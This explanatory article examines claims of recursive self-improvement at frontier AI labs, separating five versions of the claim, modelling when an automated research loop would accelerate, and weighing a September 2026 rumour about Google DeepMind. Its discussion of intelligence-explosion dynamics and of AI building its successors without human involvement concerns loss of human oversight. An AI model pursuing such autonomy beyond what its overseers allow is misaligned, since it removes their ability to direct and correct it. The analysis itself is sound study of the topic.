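# Rumours of recursive self-improvement at AI labs, and how to assess unverified claims of capability jumps

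## What a claim of recursive self-improvement asserts

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve their own. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical matter for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, when they began using their own models for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new models. Some labs now publish figures on the extent of this use. Unofficial claims that a lab "has RSI", or has made a sudden leap in capability, also circulate through leaks, anonymous posts and executives' remarks. One such rumour, about Google DeepMind, spread in September 2026.

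People outside a lab can seldom check a claim like this, because much of the evidence concerns internal models, which the lab uses but has not released. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the pace of research because most of it happens within the labs. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had just let four researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks at the company. METR published its conclusions in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so most readers cannot tell how convincing the data are.

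The other obstacle is the phrase itself, which people use for claims of very different strength.

### From Good's argument to the labs' usage

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded, in a passage Gizmodo quotes at length, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

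Good's argument depends heavily on the word "all", because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity beats them at machine design by definition. The argument supports much weaker conclusions about a machine that runs experiments as well as a skilled researcher but chooses research goals badly. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes Claude in roughly those terms. Good's argument also leaves the speed open, since better machines could follow one another at a growing, steady or shrinking pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later recast the idea as a question about growth rates: how much a system gains when it reinvests its intelligence in improving intelligence.

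For decades, recursive self-improvement (RSI) was mostly a topic for theorists. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's June essay. OpenAI wrote of early signs of RSI in its own systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched an RSI Lab. By September, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had remarked that OpenAI published a post on the subject without spelling out the acronym. He called RSI "their new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the industry's older and equally loosely defined name for its goal.

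Labs disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026) that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. RSI in the broader sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. No lab has announced RSI in the stricter sense. Favaro and Clark, who use the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, write that "We are not there yet".

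OpenAI's usage falls between these. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" and refers separately to "full RSI", which makes RSI a scale with an end point. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next one, then clarified that people still took part. Press accounts can change the meaning again. Anthropic's definition uses the words "fully autonomously", but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* uses "with little human input". A lab in which a few people still choose the goals would meet the magazine's definition but not Anthropic's.

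### Five versions of the claim

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" can refer to any of five claims, from weakest to strongest: assistance, delegation, measured acceleration, autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration.

*Assistance* means that AI does part of the work of making the next model while people direct it. Writing code is the standard example. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Even this modest claim depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that such numbers suggest a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". That seems right if one considers only the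 code figures.

With *delegation*, people hand over a whole research task and judge the result. In an example Anthropic published in April 2026, its researchers gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

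OpenAI also made a claim of delegation when it said in a September 2026 post that it had achieved an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. It disclosed in the same post that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its model R&D also describes supervised work. According to the company's explanation, reported by the Los Angeles Times, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

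*Measured acceleration* is a claim about results: models are improving faster than they used to, mostly because of AI. An acceleration factor measures the speedup by dividing the current rate of capability progress by the rate in an earlier period. For example, METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, with AI as the main cause. An acceleration factor is easy to confuse with uplift, which is how much faster people or teams work with AI than they would without it. Uplift can be large while acceleration stays small, because the steps that nobody has sped up limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck when the typical engineer began merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

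*Autonomy* means that AI builds its successor without people. There is no real case to point to, but Clark, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), imagines each Claude model building the next one "without human involvement". In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, the German journalist Martin Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, although it could already optimise small parts of its own software, such as the code that controls how quickly a model trains. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that current models could not break a goal like "develop a superintelligence" into smaller tasks, or judge well enough whether their own results were any good. Yang thought the second problem, verification, was the real gap.

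Progress can speed up substantially before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's argument about risk overlooked this possibility.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the strongest version, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. As Luisa Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a lab hands a big share of its coding and experiments to AI, so the next, more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models of this process predict that many years of progress at the current rate would take only months.

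A lab that doubles its pace once and then holds it there has accelerated, but its acceleration does not sustain itself. Autonomy would not guarantee the loop either, since an AI might build its successor unaided and take as long as people would have. The loop depends on whether each gain in ability outweighs the rising difficulty of the next one. The five versions are ordered by how much each one asserts, and a lab need not go through them in sequence, since Rodriguez's loop could begin while people are still supervising.

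Suppose an anonymous account had posted in mid-November 2026 that Anthropic "has RSI". As a claim of assistance, the post would be true, according to the company's own figures. As a claim of delegation, it would be true for many well-specified tasks. As a claim of measured acceleration, it would be supported by METR's estimate, though outsiders could not check much of the reasoning. As a claim of autonomy, it would be false, because METR concluded, in McCandlish's summary, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Nobody had publicly demonstrated the fifth version, a loop that sustains itself. Whoever wrote the post could later point to whichever reading had worked out best. A rumour that doesn't specify a version cannot be scored, so it is more useful to treat it as five separate claims than to argue over whether it is "basically true".

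### A better model and a new way of making models

Rumours often confuse RSI with a capability jump, meaning a new model that is far better than the one before it. RSI concerns how a lab makes its models, and either can occur without the other. A jump can come from using more compute (computing power) on a training run, or from a human researcher's good idea. A lab can also hand much of its daily research work to AI without seeing a jump, if compute limits how many experiments it can run. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a large change in how the lab works, but the company cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such metrics.

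From outside a lab, it can be hard to tell a one-off step from a lasting change of slope, because the two look much the same until later models arrive, and the lab sees those first. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and Claude Mythos, with its dramatic hacking abilities, came two months later. Benjamin Todd considered these releases in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to say whether an acceleration had begun. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thought Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR had included, ruled this out.

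Two measures recur in these disputes. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score; the research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Eric Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates how one gets from such scores to an acceleration: if an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate has doubled. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

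The other measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Both measures describe models, so they can reveal a jump and, with enough data points, a change of rate, but not the cause.

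### Base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

Weighing a rumour also takes three ideas from probability, which an office rumour can illustrate. Suppose staff hear that the head of their department is about to resign. Over the years they have heard ten such rumours, and one proved true. That share, 10% or odds of 1 to 9, is the base rate. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. Without special knowledge, the base rate is a sensible prior.

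Then someone notices packing boxes in the manager's office. Suppose boxes appear in 60% of cases where a manager is leaving and in 15% of cases where the manager is staying, perhaps because the office is being redecorated. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 60 divided by 15, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The rumour is now much more credible but still more likely false than true. If a third colleague heard the rumour from the same source and repeats it, the probability should hardly change, because people repeat false rumours about as readily as true ones and the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

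Evidence can't change a prior of zero, since no likelihood ratio can raise it. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian statistician as well as a theorist of machines, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. A reader who finds autonomous AI research far-fetched has the same reason to give it a small probability rather than zero.

The prior and the likelihood ratio both depend on which version of recursive self-improvement is being claimed. Rumours that a lab uses AI to write code have proved true much more often than rumours that an AI builds its successor alone, so the two need different priors. A leaked screenshot of agents writing training code is about as likely if the lab's AI only assists researchers as it is if the AI works autonomously, so it confirms the assistance but barely changes the odds of autonomy.

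## What a self-accelerating research loop requires

A research loop keeps accelerating on its own only if AI ability improves faster than further improvements become harder to make. A very simple mathematical model is enough to work out when that happens.

### The simplest model

Let A be the quality of a lab's AI software, measured so that doubling A halves the compute needed to reach the same capability. Let R be all the research done so far, and assume that A = R^r, where r is the return to research. Doubling the total research then quadruples A if r = 2, but raises it by only about 62% if r = 0.7. Assume also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the rate of research is proportional to A.

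For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is also twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months per doubling, if the first takes 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | Acceleration |
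| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | Fading growth |

With r = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Some limit must stop the acceleration before then. With r = 0.7, each round takes longer than the last even though AI does all the research, so Good's explosion requires an r greater than 1.

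### What the model leaves out

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers speeds up research only as far as their labour can substitute for compute, for instance by choosing better experiments. Without that substitution, the extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

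Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from variation in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same work that software advances alone could not set off an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, yet researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

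Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some runs. In the r = 2 case above, the sixth doubling would take about two months, less than one such run. Labs can partly get around this by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of the loop, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity.

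Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, because software can check the answers. Much of AI research allows similarly quick checks, whereas biology often depends on slow and costly experiments. A lab could therefore have a fast loop for easily verified tasks and see much less improvement elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

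A constant r can describe ideas that get harder to find at a steady rate, but not methods that approach a natural limit. If a kernel, the low-level code that runs a computation on a chip, is 50% efficient, nobody can improve it more than twofold. Partial automation creates a similar limit. Suppose two steps of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute. Total compute falls by almost half and stays there until someone improves the other step. For such reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that may later stall.

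The same arithmetic applies to work that still needs people, a bottleneck METR looked for in its review of Anthropic. If people must do 10% of the work and AI completes the other 90% instantly, research goes only ten times faster. That limit rises as the human share shrinks, so how fast automation spreads matters as well as how far it has spread. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or for how long.

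### Estimates of r

If algorithmic efficiency has been growing steadily, r is roughly its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are logarithmic rates, so a yearly tripling counts as ln 3. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year, because researcher numbers and chips have both grown at about that pace. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. The table applies their formula to four of the estimates they collect. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage of training.

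| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure and so take r to be 1, the boundary value. The other rows give values above and below 1. Research effort is also uncertain, because no lab publishes how it divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

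Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, Anson Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the uncertainty substantial. Even within that range, reaching a tenfold pace in the simple model takes nearly three times as long with r = 1.2 as with r = 1.9.

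### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI currently does only part of the research, so r > 1 is not enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much capability a lab gains from more efficient algorithms and by how much research effort it gains from more capable AI. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

On Epoch's capability index, the ECI, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. With r = 1, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

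The actual gain is the hardest term to measure. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no clear speedup and that recent models gave a fourfold speedup, based on Anthropic engineers' own estimates. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have needed to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. The economists therefore judged that feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appeared to be getting stronger.

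That judgement depends a good deal on the assumption that r = 1. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the 9% estimate would just pass it. But the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and speeding up engineers' tasks usually raises total research output by less. The newest models may also provide a larger gain than the average over 16 points shows. It seems fair to conclude that the threshold has probably not been reached yet, but how far away it is remains very uncertain.

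Chan and colleagues reached much the same view of the present in their paper of 28 September 2026, but put more weight on what could follow. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite. Their central argument is that AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one such company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Each improvement in efficiency would then enlarge this workforce further.

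The paper states that AI has not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is likely approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Press coverage sometimes made stronger claims than the paper. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that self-automating models "will create" an intelligence explosion, although he added further down that the paper's authors consider it far from certain.

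In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028. This forecast concerns autonomy, which is possible even with r below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast that is closer to measuring speed. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute) would triple by 2029.

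### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that the process will take off. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that RSI needs a closed loop, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

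He argues partly from his experience of building models. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and its builders rely on intuition to combine methods that interfere with one another. During his doctorate, people were very excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He also points out that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, however good the agents become.

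His most damaging objection to the simple model is about numbers. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI researchers contribute to progress as human ones do, which lets them use the history of human research to predict the effects of automated research. If 10,000 agents mostly repeat one another's ideas, that assumption fails, and the "millions of researchers" in the 22-author paper would contribute only as much as a far smaller number.

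A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck. A person's limit of 40 agents stops mattering if an AI can manage the other agents. Lambert had already argued in the essay that AI managers will soon run into the same problem, but he gives no measurement to support this. Another commenter argued that models will generate nearly unlimited useful training data in mathematics and then in programming, which would weaken the complexity argument in those fields.

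In a July METR note about their paper, Cunningham and Whitfill considered several of the same bottlenecks as Lambert, though they were not responding to him. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lambert's position is therefore plausible but unproven. It is also hard to test, because he does not say which measure of progress should look linear. On the ECI, a straight line already corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. A year of unusually fast progress would not refute him either, because he expected one and thinks people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

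### What a lab would have to show

To support a claim of the strongest version of RSI, a lab would first need results from several successive rounds. One interval is compatible with any value of r. Two intervals give a ratio, but a single good idea can shorten one interval without changing the next. Three or four intervals, each shorter than the last by a similar factor, would be much harder to explain any other way. With r = 1.2, each interval is only about 11% shorter than the last, a difference that noise in benchmark scores could easily hide. Each interval must also be the time taken to achieve the same gain in efficiency. Product release dates are unsuitable because a company can speed up releases by making smaller improvements.

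The lab would then have to account for compute. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. No lab is likely to stop buying chips, so it would have to publish how much compute it used for each model, for experiments and for running AI researchers, and show that efficiency still accelerated after allowing for that compute. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A change like that might shorten an interval or two, but it cannot continue for long because a share cannot exceed 100%. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This is a real feedback loop, but it depends on customers and chip factories, so a lab shouldn't present it as AI improving its own software.

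Finally, the lab would have to separate the AI's contribution from that of its staff. Staff numbers at frontier labs have been growing two- to threefold a year. The lab could give the new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the old one, with equal compute, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity, a term they could only guess at. The lab could compare the result with their 15% threshold, adjusted for its own estimate of r, and repeat the trial with each model generation to see whether the gain persists.

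Acceleration takes time to detect. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles in about 7.6 months. Even with r = 2, the next two doublings would take about 5.4 and 3.8 months, so a lab would need nearly 17 months of records to observe three shrinking intervals. A lab whose loop became self-sustaining last month could not yet have seen this pattern in its own results.

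## The Google DeepMind rumour of September 2026

In September 2026 a rumour spread on X that Google DeepMind had achieved recursive self-improvement. The evidence was a coded message from one anonymous account, a screenshot from another and a story about access keys. Nobody produced measurements of successive models. Many people still found the rumour persuasive because it matched what Google and the press had published in the previous ten days.

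### What Google had already said

Google was behind its rivals. Gemini 3 had briefly led the field in November 2025 before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. 一色 reports in *GoogleはAI競争に負けたのか* that on 5 August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed its day-to-day management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a new research lab. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that month that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab". A blogger at Birchtree thought this overdramatic and pointed out in *How cooked is Gemini?* that Google could release something impressive any day.

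Google's leaders were open about wanting RSI. In the spring, co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding models were a step towards AI that improves itself, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Search Engine Journal quoted him as saying "I'm deep into self-improvement game". In an essay discussed in Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis wrote that "recursively self-improving systems" on the horizon would need robust safeguards.

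On 2 September Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a new version of its smaller, cheaper line of models. Its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, attributes part of the progress to "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shao noted that this was a more direct claim than Google had made before. In May it had used the term "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game, and in August it had described a three-agent loop that helped train a robotics model.

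This announcement is the best evidence in the episode because Google knows how it made the model, but it supports only a limited claim. In the next sentence, Google attributed the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations", including training on cybersecurity. It did not specify what the loops changed, how much they contributed or who set their goals. The statement about loops would also be true if engineers had left agents running overnight to test variants of a model and fix its weaknesses.

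The gains were uneven. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the new model scored 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 81.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the failure rate halved in three weeks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the score rose only from 60.4% to 61.6%, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it fell slightly. Some of the improvement came from doing more work per task. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that at high reasoning effort the new model produced 30% more output and cost about 40% more per task.

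DeepMind's own researchers were less restrained. Shunyu Yao called the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI". *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* (新浪网, 2026), an article by the Chinese AI outlet Xinzhiyuan that Sina carried on 13 September, reports that Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents at DeepMind, wrote that this was what it looks like when the RSI flywheel starts to compound. Compounding would be the strongest version of the claim, and one three-week interval cannot establish it. Jiang's job is more informative than his remark because it means DeepMind had people working on something it called RSI before any leak.

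Business Insider reported on 9 September that Brin was dissatisfied with Gemini's progress and was pressing staff to concentrate on RSI. Eight current and former employees described his growing influence, according to *Campur Tangan Sergey Brin Makin Besar di Gemini* (2026), an article in the Indonesian daily Jawa Pos. He worked from a converted kitchenette next to Kavukcuoglu and obtained chips for the Gemini team outside the usual process. Employees are well placed to know what a founder wants and which teams get chips. But Brin would have had less reason to complain about the pace if he already had a self-improving system, so the report is, if anything, slight evidence against the stronger versions of the rumour.

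### The posts of 11 September

On the evening of 11 September, an account called lyra, which posts leaks, wrote "huge congRatulationS Indeed! @GoogleDeepMind". The stray capitals spell RSI. An employee may have told lyra about a breakthrough, but anyone who had read Google's announcement or the Business Insider report could have chosen the same three letters. Фокус's *Искусственный интеллект Google мог создать более умную версию самого себя* describes lyra as an authoritative insider but lists no earlier leaks that came true. The post gave no details that could turn out to be wrong, so lyra risked little by writing it.

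A few hours later another account, Lentils, posted a screenshot of what looked like a response from Google's API, the interface through which outside software uses Gemini. The screenshot listed a model named "rsi-model-liverl-le". Lentils asked readers to imagine that DeepMind also had ten related training slots, numbered 00 to 09.

Then lyra told Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio, that there was no need to revoke all of DeepMind's API keys (which work like passwords for software) out of fear. Lyra added that the keys came from DeepMind employees and gave access to more than 1,000 internal checkpoints, or saved versions of models. According to Фокус, Kilpatrick replied that he had no idea which keys lyra meant. The article on 新浪网 leaves out his reply and reports that Google and DeepMind had said nothing.

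The story about the keys impressed people because Google seemed to have panicked. But lyra is its only source, and a company would revoke leaked employee keys whatever its models could do. *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that security researchers had found nearly 3,000 Google keys on public websites that also worked for Gemini, and that Google said it already had measures to detect and block leaked keys. Those keys belonged to customers rather than DeepMind staff, but the reason for blocking them is the same. If Google did revoke keys that night, lyra probably had real access to something, which would make the screenshot more credible but RSI no more likely.

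Kilpatrick's reply is also weak evidence, because he may not have known what Google's security staff were doing and he did not deny that the model existed. But his reply does leave lyra as the only source for the revocation.

### How to read a leaked model name

A screenshot like this raises three separate questions: whether the entry is real, what its name refers to, and what that thing can do.

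Nobody outside Google verified that the entry was real. API responses are plain text, which anyone can edit before taking a screenshot. According to the screenshot, the model accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and produced up to 65,536. 新浪网 pointed out that both limits match existing Gemini models and said the name might belong to an internal test or a prank. The match hardly helps to tell a real entry from a fake, because a real internal model would probably have the usual limits, and so would a competent fake copied from Google's public documentation.

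Even if the entry was real, "rsi" could stand for a team, a project, a goal or a test, because employees name experiments for their own convenience. DeepMind had staff working on RSI agents, so it would be surprising if none of their models carried the label. The numbered slots fit this reading well, because research teams routinely run several variants of an experiment side by side. A lab that had only started trying to build self-improving AI would produce the same list of names as a lab that had succeeded.

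Users on X took "LiveRL" to mean live reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from feedback while people use it. Google has not explained the term. Even if they were right, such a model could improve with use, as a spam filter does when it learns from corrections, without doing AI research or helping to create a successor. People may still have written its training method, chosen what counts as success and decided what to build next.

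The same problem limits what lyra could have learned from 1,000 checkpoints. Someone with access to them could test how capable each model was, and might well discover a capability jump before the public did. But they could not tell from a checkpoint who designed the experiments that produced it. For that, they would need research logs, internal measurements or an account from someone on the team.

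A leak of names can become stronger evidence if someone else independently retrieves the same entry, or if a product later appears with a name and specifications that only an insider could have known. Either would confirm the leaker's access, but the leaker's interpretation of the name would still need separate evidence.

### Whether the pieces confirmed one another

新浪网 reported that the rumour spread widely because the screenshot closely matched recent reports about Google. But Google's announcement and the Business Insider report were already public when the screenshot appeared, and a hoaxer would have had good reason to make it match them. The match would have been more impressive if the screenshot had come first.

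The two accounts may not have been independent either. Lentils posted within hours of lyra and then backed lyra in the dispute over the keys, writing "I smell fear". If both accounts used the same keys, their posts came from a single leak. If Lentils invented the entry after seeing lyra's hint, the second post confirmed nothing. Readers who thought they had found a hint, a document and a guilty reaction may have had only one source.

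Press coverage then spread the rumour without adding to it. 华尔街见闻's *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* is the same Xinzhiyuan article that Sina carried. The article also went further than Google's words. It translated the sentence about agentic loops, then interpreted it to mean that Google might already have achieved RSI and used it to raise Gemini's version number by 0.1. At least one X user saw further confirmation in a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that RSI was starting to happen across the industry.

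### The missing flagship

The main evidence against the rumour was that Google could not release its best model. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the company's website still listed it as "coming soon" in early September, and Google later shelved it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Shao, developers had discarded internal candidates because the models did not improve enough on Flash. Google's best available model, 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

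If Google had possessed an AI that could build better successors unaided, it would presumably have used it on the flagship first. The flagship's delay is therefore strong evidence against autonomy and against a loop that was already compounding, but much less so against the weaker versions of the rumour. Changing a large model takes more compute, whereas several teams can try different changes to Flash in parallel. Agents might have been speeding up work on the small models while the large one was stuck, a possibility Shao also considered. A very recent advance might also not have reached any product yet.

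Google's three Flash releases in six weeks do not settle the matter, since release dates are a poor measure of progress and quick releases can come from slow projects run in parallel. Shortly before the rumour, Kilpatrick interviewed Kavukcuoglu about Gemini 3.6 and 3.7, the two versions before 3.8. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, Kavukcuoglu said that many of the changes in those versions "go back like a year or more". He also said that the basic training methods remained the same, but declined to discuss changes to the model's architecture.

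Google trailed its competitors, which made the strict reading of the rumour even less plausible. In early August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had not yet achieved full RSI and that people still chose the research goals. For the strict reading to be true, Google would have had to overtake every competitor and achieve full RSI in about five weeks.

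### What Google did next

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for restricted use on 30 September and opened it to the public in mid-October. In a video about Argon, Brin said that Google was starting to enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement (RSI), with researchers and models working side by side on the next version. Jawa Pos took his remarks from Business Insider for its report *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026). Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on RSI and AI for science, wrote on X that the RSI flywheel changes gear when the team that refines models after their main training asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips.

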